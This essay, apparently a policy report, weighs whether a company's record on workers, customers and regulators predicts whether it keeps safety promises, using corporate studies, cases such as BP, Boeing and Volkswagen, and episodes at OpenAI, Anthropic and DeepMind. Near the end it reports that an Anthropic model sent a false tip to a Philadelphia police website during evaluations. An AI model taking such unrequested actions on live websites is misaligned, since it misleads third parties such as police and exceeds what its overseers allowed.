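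That argument depends on what the company stood to lose. The median penalty for wage theft in Raghunandan's data was about $12,000 for each year in which the theft occurred, which is tiny for companies of this size. Companies may have treated these penalties as a cost of doing business, and their executives might be much less willing to break a promise about catastrophic harm.

A company's code of ethics is the closest thing in this research to a voluntary safety promise. Kedia and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Mathews, who examined 212 companies' codes and found little or no association between what the codes contained and whether the companies broke the law. A frontier safety framework is usually more specific than a code of ethics, and outsiders can check parts of it. But the official has no statistical evidence that companies that write better promises behave better, and none on how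 often companies with clean legal records keep voluntary promises once doing so becomes expensive.

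## Does good conduct in ordinary business survive pressure?

The developer that the official is dealing with may have no fines, publish thoughtful policies, treat its staff well and keep its word to customers. The studies of penalties and restatements measured how far bad conduct spreads, so they don't show whether that good conduct would last once a promise became expensive to keep.

### Companies that say they are responsible

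Many large companies publish social responsibility reports, which cover matters such as pollution and working conditions. In *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior*, Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer (2024) tested whether companies that publish them behave better. They followed 487 of the world's largest companies from 2003 to 2013, when the reports were mostly voluntary. They measured misconduct by using a British database of critical news stories to count violations of ten United Nations principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption.

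Judging from the study's averages, about 36% of the companies that published reports had at least one case of misconduct in the following year, compared with 28% of those that didn't. The companies that published had also behaved worse three years before publishing. Reitmaier and colleagues conclude that companies use the reports mainly to protect their image.

There are reasons to doubt that the reports themselves increase misconduct. To separate the effect of reporting from differences between companies, the researchers used each company's age and the share of its stock that trades freely. They assumed that neither affects misconduct directly, but Miller found that penalised companies tend to be older. They also estimate that publishing a report raises the chance of misconduct the next year by 28 to 45 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the raw gap is 8 points.

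Press attention could explain part of the gap too. The database recorded misconduct in 62% of firm-years for British companies, 33% for American ones and 5% for Indian ones, differences that probably reflect where its compilers looked more than how companies behaved. The researchers checked for this kind of bias and still found the link. But it disappeared in the data for 2014 to 2018, which they attribute to new laws that made reporting compulsory. They also cite a 2016 study by Christensen, who found that companies faced fewer lawsuits after publishing a report.

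The official can safely conclude that a responsibility report is not a sign of good conduct, but she shouldn't treat it as a warning. Reports also barely distinguish companies now, because more than 90% of the 250 largest published one by 2017, according to a KPMG survey cited in Chicago Booth Review. Nearly all the leading AI developers likewise have a frontier safety framework, so she learns little from the mere fact that a company has one.

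In the same data, about 57% of companies with at least one case of misconduct in a given year also had one four years later, compared with 20% of the rest. Part of this difference must arise because some companies attract more press attention year after year, but past misconduct was still a far better predictor than whether a company had published a report.

Reitmaier and colleagues also studied something closer to a safety promise. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, clothing companies and retailers began to sign an accord on fire and building safety. The table shows how often each group of companies had at least one case of misconduct in a year.

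| Group | 2000–2012 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the accord (34 companies) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Same industries, did not sign (89 companies) | 17.8% | 24.5% |
| Other large companies | 28.1% | 20.7% |

The researchers interpret this as greenwashing, since the companies that signed had worse records and didn't improve. But the records of companies that didn't sign worsened more, at least before adjusting for size, industry and other differences. The measure also covers every kind of misconduct, from tax avoidance to oil spills, so a company could have made all its Bangladeshi factories safe, as promised, and still have scored badly.

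### What employees think of their managers

Companies also advertise their values. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that 85% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 devote part of their website to corporate culture. The investment bank Goldman Sachs put "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" on the first page of its share prospectus.

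The values that companies advertise seem to reveal very little. *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), an early version of the research, found no correlation between advertised values and those held by employees, or even managers. The finished version, *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), found that advertised values made no apparent difference to performance, but that companies performed better when employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. The employees' opinions came from surveys of staff at more than 1,000 American companies (Chicago Booth Review, 2014).

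This suggests that the official should ask a developer's staff about their leaders instead of reading its statement of values. The finding doesn't show that well-regarded leaders keep safety promises, because Guiso and colleagues measured financial performance. The economist Peter Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, points out that the data compare companies at a single point in time, so success might have improved employees' opinions of their managers. Employees can also judge only what they see, and the receptionists at VoiceTel trusted their managers while deceiving callers all day.

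Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity, which gives the official a reason to reassess a developer that sells its shares to the public. They found that traditional measures of governance made little difference. That result fits poorly with the structure view, although such measures seldom capture whether anyone can stop a dangerous product.

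### Can good deeds make misconduct easier?

Some psychologists think that people who have done something good feel entitled to a lapse afterwards, an effect they call moral licensing. If companies behaved the same way, a developer's good record would be a reason for the official to worry about it.

According to Nealon's summary for the University of California, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) found some evidence that companies were more likely to behave irresponsibly after behaving responsibly, and that this tendency was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested the idea on workers hired to transcribe text. More of them cheated the employer when it linked the job to a charitable donation, according to Nautilus.

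The psychological evidence for moral licensing is shaky, though. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg pooled 91 experiments in 2015 and found a modest effect. Kuper and Bott reanalysed that evidence in 2019 and concluded that the true effect might be much smaller, or even zero, because journals' preference for positive results can inflate the estimate. It is also unclear how licensing would work in a large company, where the people who run the charity programme rarely decide whether to release a product. A correlation between good and bad conduct could also reflect company size, since big companies may do more of both than small ones.

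Writers on moral licensing often illustrate it with scandals. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* mentions Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed in an accounting fraud. But many philanthropists have run companies that never collapsed. The official shouldn't hold a developer's good works against it, though she needn't give it much credit for them.

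Averages like these also can't show what happens inside a company when a particular promise becomes expensive to keep, but official investigations and court records do show this for a few companies.

### BP: repairs promised after an explosion

BP's conduct in ordinary business was poor. In February 2004, traders at one of its American subsidiaries bought more propane than was available on a major pipeline system, then sold some of it at inflated prices. Other traders and buyers lost about $53 million, according to the Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million* (2007). BP accepted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets certain terms. Courts later threw out the charges against four of the traders. On the same day in 2007 that the agreement was announced, BP agreed to plead guilty over an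 Alaskan pipeline that had leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. The Department of Justice said the company had ignored many warning signs of corrosion.

BP made the safety promise after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. Six months later, it reached a settlement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* explains that BP agreed to let an independent auditor examine how the refinery managed its hazards, and to carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations. BP had four years to do this. The agreement was legally binding, unlike most AI safety promises.

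Keeping its earlier safety agreement with OSHA was expensive for BP. When the company settled with OSHA again in 2010, it committed at least $500 million to protecting workers at its Texas City refinery. OSHA could fine it at most $7,000 a day for leaving a hazard uncorrected.

In October 2009, a month after the deadline, OSHA announced that BP had failed to correct 270 hazards covered by the settlement and had committed 439 new wilful violations. The refinery's manager replied that "we are in full compliance", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*. OSHA then discovered that it had counted 29 of the 270 hazards twice. BP paid the full corrected penalty of $50.6 million, about a tenth of what it had agreed to spend on the refinery. OSHA's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) acknowledged that BP had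 made many safety changes but said the company had missed "several extremely important terms". OSHA and BP later settled 409 of the 439 other citations for $13 million, according to OSHA's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*.

By then BP had caused a much larger disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) restated its finding that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The judge assigned BP 67% of the blame, according to JURIST's *Federal judge finds BP bears majority of responsibility for Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2014). He also criticised BP's "profit-driven decisions", according to Breslow's *Judge: BP Acted with "Gross Negligence" in Gulf Oil Spill* (2014).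 BP said that the evidence didn't support the finding and that it would appeal, according to ISHN's *BP “strongly disagrees” with Gulf of Mexico court decision* (2014).

OSHA published its findings about Texas City six months before the explosion, and anyone who read them had good reason to doubt BP's safety promises elsewhere, though no outsider could have predicted which well would explode. The propane case would have added little, because the refinery and the pipeline were enough to support the same conclusion.

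Of the four cases here, this one best supports the character view. The propane traders, the refinery and the well belonged to different parts of the company, and BP had replaced its chief executive in 2007, which suggests that the problem went beyond one manager or site. Federal investigators of the refinery explosion blamed deficiencies "at all levels of the BP Corporation". The incentive view also fits, because BP saved far more by delaying repairs than it risked in penalties. Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011) reports that a presidential commission also found serious mistakes by two contractors at the well, Halliburton and Transocean, and said that these cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. If other oil companies would have taken similar risks, BP's character explains less of its conduct than it seems to.

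### Boeing: candour with the regulator

Boeing's earlier record was mixed. In 2006 it paid $615 million to settle allegations that it had improperly used a competitor's documents and recruited a Pentagon official who handled its contracts. But airlines had long trusted its aircraft, and Boeing made generous commitments to these customers. For example, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, it promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each 737 MAX if pilots needed simulator training to fly it.

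Boeing also had to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about features of the aircraft that affected pilot training, including MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The promise to Southwest added to the pressure to mislead the FAA, because the agency might have required simulator training if it had fully understood the software.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). A jury later acquitted the only employee who stood trial.

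In the agreement, Boeing made a new promise to set up a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" such a programme. Boeing said it had honoured the terms. No court held a trial on the question, though the Fifth Circuit later wrote as if the breach were established.

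What followed shows how weak the penalty for a breach can be, even when prosecutors are enforcing the promise:

- Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge did not approve the deal, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In May 2025 the Department agreed not to prosecute after all, in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms.
- The judge dismissed the charge that November. He warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public but said the law gave him no grounds to refuse, according to ArcaMax.
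- In March 2026 the appeals court rejected the families' challenge. It has since declined to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had ruled their challenge premature in 2023 and now ruled it too late. Civil claims continue. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to one victim's family, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

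Before the crashes, an outsider would have learned little from Boeing's ordinary business. The procurement scandal was more than a decade old, and the company's customers were mostly satisfied. The 2021 promise was easier to judge because, a month after Boeing signed the agreement, the FAA announced that the company had not met all its obligations under a 2015 settlement, in which it had promised to improve its compliance with safety rules. Boeing had already broken nearly the same kind of promise to a regulator.

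The case favours the incentive view, since Boeing had a clear financial reason to play down MCAS and has so far avoided a conviction. It also gives some support to the structure view, because the FAA delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to Boeing's own employees and so depended heavily on the company to tell it what mattered.

### Johnson & Johnson: poisoned capsules and talc

Johnson & Johnson is the standard example of a company that behaved well under pressure. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of its painkiller Tylenol in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. The company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost it roughly $100 million, although it was not to blame and nobody had found a bottle poisoned at the factory. Executives credited the recall to the company's Credo, a 1943 statement that puts the people who use its products ahead of shareholders.

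The Tylenol recall was expensive, but it isn't clear that acting with integrity cost the company much money overall. Tylenol had more than a third of its market before the deaths, and frightened customers had already stopped buying it. A dramatic recall was probably also the best way to save the brand, which regained most of its market share within about a year.

Johnson & Johnson was meanwhile giving assurances about another product, its talc baby powder. Talc can contain asbestos because the two minerals sometimes form together. In 1976, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering limits on asbestos in cosmetics, the company told the agency that tests of talc produced in 1972 and 1973 had detected no asbestos. Parents and regulators relied on this statement about a product much as they would rely on a promise to do something.

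The company faced very different pressure than it had over Tylenol. An admission would have endangered one of its best-known brands and invited lawsuits. Silence carried little immediate risk because cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear, and few patients would have suspected baby powder.

In 2018 Lisa Girion of Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that at least three laboratories had found asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's talc between 1972 and 1975, and that the company had not told the FDA. The company called the article false and misleading, and it maintains that its talc was safe and free of asbestos. In 2020 a Missouri appeals court upheld a verdict for 20 women with ovarian cancer but cut the damages to about $2.1 billion. The court held that jurors could reasonably infer that the company had disregarded consumers' safety for profit. The company has won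 other talc trials. It stopped selling talc-based baby powder in North America in 2020 and elsewhere in 2023. Courts have rejected three attempts to settle the claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, most recently in 2025.

An outsider in 1983 who judged the company's talc by its handling of Tylenol would have trusted the baby powder more, and would probably have been wrong. The company gave its assurance to the FDA six years before the Tylenol recall, so the difference can't be explained by a good company getting worse later. If the Reuters account is right, the company was candid about Tylenol during the same period that it was silent about talc.

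This is strong evidence for the incentive view. The Tylenol deaths were front-page news, an outsider had caused them, and openness helped the brand. The talc hazard was hidden, the company would have been blamed for it, and openness might have destroyed the brand. Someone who holds the character view could reply that different people handled the two products, but then the official can't infer much about how one was handled from how the other was.

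### Volkswagen: strong worker representation and false emissions tests

Few large companies give their employees as much formal power as Volkswagen. Employees' representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and the company can't build or move a factory without a two-thirds majority of that board. But in 2005 it emerged that managers had been buying luxury trips and prostitutes for leaders of the works council, the body that represents staff. Peter Hartz, the personnel chief, was convicted in 2007. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* notes that outsiders had also responded well to Volkswagen's reports on its efforts to make its cars greener.

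Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars in the United States and certified to regulators that they met the limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. A stricter American standard had put the company under pressure. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the standard and attract enough buyers.

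Volkswagen engineers instead wrote software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States. When American regulators began asking questions in 2014, employees misled them for more than a year. The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making false statements, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

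Neither Volkswagen's treatment of its workers nor its reputation for sustainability would have helped an outsider predict any of this. The Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked it as the leading carmaker only days before regulators announced the deception in September 2015. The industry's history was a better guide, since seven makers of heavy diesel engines had agreed in 1998 to spend about $1 billion to settle American allegations that they used similar software. But it was a direct check that exposed Volkswagen, when researchers at West Virginia University drove its cars on ordinary roads and measured the exhaust.

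This case supports the structure view. The worker representatives had power over jobs and factories, but they were not responsible for checking engine software, and there is no public evidence that they knew about it. They also had a reason to want the cars to sell. Employees who hold valuable shares in an AI developer may be in a similar position, so their contentment is not an independent check on a release.

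### Why four disasters can't settle the question

These four cases are well documented because something went badly wrong. They can therefore show how a promise fails, but not how often an outsider would be right to infer a company's safety conduct from its other dealings.

Suppose that 20 companies out of 1,000 have a safety disaster, and that 12 of those 20 had a bad record in other areas beforehand. Whether this supports the character view depends on how many of the other 980 companies also had bad records.

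| | Bad records are uncommon | Bad records are common |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a bad record | 300 | 600 |
| Disasters among them | 12 (4%) | 12 (2%) |
| Companies with a clean record | 700 | 400 |
| Disasters among them | 8 (1.1%) | 8 (2%) |

A bad record makes a disaster 3.5 times as likely in the middle column but makes no difference in the right-hand column. A researcher who studied only the 20 disasters would see the same thing in both.

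Hindsight makes the problem worse. After a disaster, journalists and lawyers search the company's record, and they usually find earlier misconduct because regulators penalise so many large companies. For example, few people outside the energy markets would remember BP's propane trading if the Deepwater Horizon disaster had not happened.

Johnson & Johnson and Volkswagen, like VoiceTel, at least show that admirable conduct in one part of a business doesn't guarantee honesty in another.

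A fair sample would start with companies that had made costly safety promises by a certain date, whatever happened afterwards. Scorers who did not know which promises a company later broke would rate its other conduct, using only what outsiders knew at the time. Researchers would also record whether keeping each promise ever became expensive.

Such a sample would have to include companies with bad labour records and no safety failures. Ryanair, the Irish airline, is a plausible example. It refused to recognise trade unions until 2017 and has had bitter disputes with its pilots and cabin crew, but it had no fatal crash in its first four decades. An official who judged its safety by its labour relations would have been wrong. However, regulators inspect airlines closely and a crash could ruin one, so Ryanair's safety record isn't a pure test of character. The sample would also need companies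 that treated everybody well and kept their promises, but almost nobody writes case studies about them.

If 2% of companies with good records broke a safety promise and 4% of those with bad records did, researchers would need about 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI industry alone can't supply that sample, because far too few AI companies have frontier safety frameworks.

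Settlements with regulators might help researchers test whether companies that behave well in ordinary business also keep their promises. BP's agreement with OSHA and Boeing's with the FAA both contained specific promises, and officials later checked whether the companies had kept them. Researchers could collect every such settlement from a given period, including the ones companies honoured, and see whether records on pay, tax or consumer protection predicted which companies complied. This would still leave out voluntary promises.

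## How AI companies have treated employees, partners and the public

Without such a study, the official has to judge AI companies by individual episodes, some much better established than others. Sometimes the company has admitted what it did, or a court or regulator has made a finding, but often there is only an accusation, which may come from a competitor. Settlements are especially confusing, because a company can pay a billion dollars without admitting anything.

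### OpenAI's exit agreements

For about five years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this in May 2024. She wrote, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

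OpenAI used agreements to secure the silence of the people who knew most about it, and this did the company no harm while the practice stayed secret. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Jacob Hilton, who said he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

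It is less clear who was responsible. Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's equity and should have. Business Insider reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the language about a month earlier and that the delay was "on me". But documents leaked to Vox show that Altman signed the 2023 corporate papers that gave the company this power over equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* cites this as a sign that he knew. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, though it was an unusual one to overlook.

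Piper reported that OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign the agreements and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned that it could exclude them from the sales in which staff turn their shares into cash. The company was still issuing the agreements on 29 April 2024. Somebody at OpenAI was evidently paying attention to them, and the company's conduct is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation that a lawyer had reused a template and nobody senior had looked at it.

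OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first article. It told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and released them from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry". The exception may have left some senior people bound by the ban. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

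OpenAI has admitted that the agreements existed and that they threatened people's equity. The claim that its contracts also discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators remains an allegation, which anonymous whistleblowers made in a complaint to the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI with the same concern.

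### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples at the time, but in 2024 one of them, Helen Toner, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety.

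After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

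OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the summary doesn't explain what caused the loss of trust (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately stated its reasons for firing Altman. This confirms that the directors thought he had not been candid with them, but the summary leaves open whether they were right.

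In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the memo ran to 52 pages and that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

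Altman denied being dishonest. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer also challenged him for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning his indirect interest.

Sworn testimony from senior colleagues is better evidence than anonymous complaints, since witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. But Sutskever and Murati had compared notes for a long time, so they don't count as two independent witnesses. Sutskever also changed sides in 2023 and supported Altman's return. He testified that he did this to keep the company from being destroyed, so he may not have changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

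The most thorough outside investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, appeared in the New Yorker in April 2026. They spoke to more than 100 people. In a WNYC Studios interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of smaller incidents. Some were trivial. Colleagues thought Altman had claimed to be a champion ping-pong player, then found that he was one of the worst in the office. (Altman said it was probably a joke.) Others were more serious, including allegations that he had misled directors and executives about which safety tests a product required.

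Much of this comes from people the official has already heard from. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who now runs a competitor. Farrow and Marantz also spent months checking lurid claims about Altman's private life that people across the industry repeated as common knowledge. They found no evidence for the claims and reported that rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, were spreading them. So the official should be wary of believing a claim about Altman merely because many people in the industry repeat it.

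The two journalists also describe a dispute between OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive right to provide certain services, and on the same day announced a deal with Amazon that Microsoft executives considered incompatible with that right. Microsoft reportedly considered suing. The executives' view is one side's reading of the contract, and Microsoft later said publicly that it believed OpenAI understood its obligations.

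Altman replied in a blog post after an attack on his home. He called the article "incendiary", but also wrote that he was not proud of "being conflict averse" or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend*. The Decoder reported that he accepted that OpenAI now has to "operate in a more predictable way". He was admitting to bad management, but his critics allege much worse than that.

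### What the jury in Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a non-profit. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable mission and enriched themselves by building a business on top of the non-profit. They denied this and said that Musk wanted to hurt a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final say, and she dismissed the claims immediately. The table is based on Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

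| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Did Musk sue in time over the alleged breach of charitable trust? | No |
| Did he sue in time over the alleged unjust enrichment? | No |
| Did OpenAI's leaders breach a charitable trust? | Not decided |
| Did Microsoft help them do so? | The jury didn't reach this; the judge dismissed the claim |
| Did Musk's own conduct bar him from suing? | Not decided |

The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had missed a three-year deadline. It did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported, so Law360 was less precise in writing that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the finding concerned only the deadline. Musk said he would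 appeal.

The trial brought out some facts about conflicts of interest. According to Musk's lawyers and the trial evidence, Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies, such as the chip maker Cerebras, that have since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. But the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety.

OpenAI has won other cases since. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In September an appeals court rejected a claim by anonymous programmers that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken their code. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that the court ruled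 on a procedural point, so the ruling is little evidence of whether the companies treated the programmers fairly.

### Anthropic's exit contracts

Some former Anthropic employees also could not criticise the company. In mid-2024, soon after the revelations about OpenAI, users of the online forum LessWrong alleged that Anthropic had asked some people to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret.

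Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had put such terms in severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He accepted that the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

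McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements were unclear about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left in 2022, replied that his agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing it. He added that Anthropic had since released him, and that McCandlish might not have known.

Anthropic has admitted the practice, though there is some disagreement about how secretive it was. It was milder than OpenAI's, because a person who refused to sign risked losing a severance payment rather than shares they had already earned. Anthropic began to remove the terms two weeks after Piper's article, so the official can't tell whether it would have done so without the scandal at OpenAI.

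### Anthropic and the pirated books

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, as Judge William Alsup detailed in a June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by authors. Co-founder Ben Mann did some of the downloading himself. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company saved money and time, and the authors learned the details only by suing.

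Anthropic later bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Judge Alsup ruled that this and training AI models on books were both lawful. But he ruled that copyright law did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies, and ordered a trial over them. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per book, the damages could in theory have exceeded $70 billion.

Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, without admitting liability. Anthropic did not dispute the downloading, so the official can treat it as established, but no jury decided how much the company owed or whether it had wilfully broken the law.

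Internal messages obtained by authors who sued Meta indicate that its staff used the same pirate library as Anthropic, after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. The judge ruled for Meta on its use of the books for training, largely because the authors had not produced enough evidence that this harmed the market for their work. Anthropic's use of the library shows that its founders were willing to cut legal corners to keep up, but it does little to distinguish them from their competitors.

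### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei publicly refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

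Anthropic went to court and has had mixed results. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarised them in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026):

- In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

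In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court had to decide whether the limits were wise.

This is the clearest case here of an AI company holding to a limit under pressure. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The designation was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away other customers that do business with the military. Hegseth had threatened it beforehand, so Anthropic's leaders knew roughly what they were risking.

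Anthropic's leaders also stood to gain from refusing. Many of the company's staff would have been dismayed if it had given in, and within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Outsiders don't know how far the leaders foresaw these benefits. Such a public refusal is weaker evidence of integrity than a private one would have been, as the incentive view would suggest.

OpenAI's conduct in the same dispute drew criticism. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman said publicly that he stood with Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same work. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The company said its contract ruled out the same two uses, then strengthened the wording after an outcry. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

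### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

Nobody at Anthropic decided to send the tip, and the company gained nothing from it. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has admitted the incident, called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

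For the official, how the two months were split between noticing the tip and telling the police matters more than the total. If Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, its monitoring was poor. If it noticed quickly and then took weeks to tell the police, it was slow to be candid with people it had wronged.

### Google DeepMind and patient records

In 2015, a year after Google bought it, DeepMind signed an agreement with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. DeepMind received the records of about 1.6 million patients to build Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. Few patients knew about this until New Scientist obtained the agreement in 2016.

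In 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law, partly because it hadn't told patients enough. The finding was against the trust, not DeepMind, but DeepMind acknowledged that it had underestimated how complex the rules on patient data were and had focused too much on building tools for doctors.

DeepMind had also assured the public that it would never connect patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 it announced that the team behind Streams would move to Google itself, and it disbanded the independent panel it had set up to review its health work. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the deal, accused DeepMind of breaking its word. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data.

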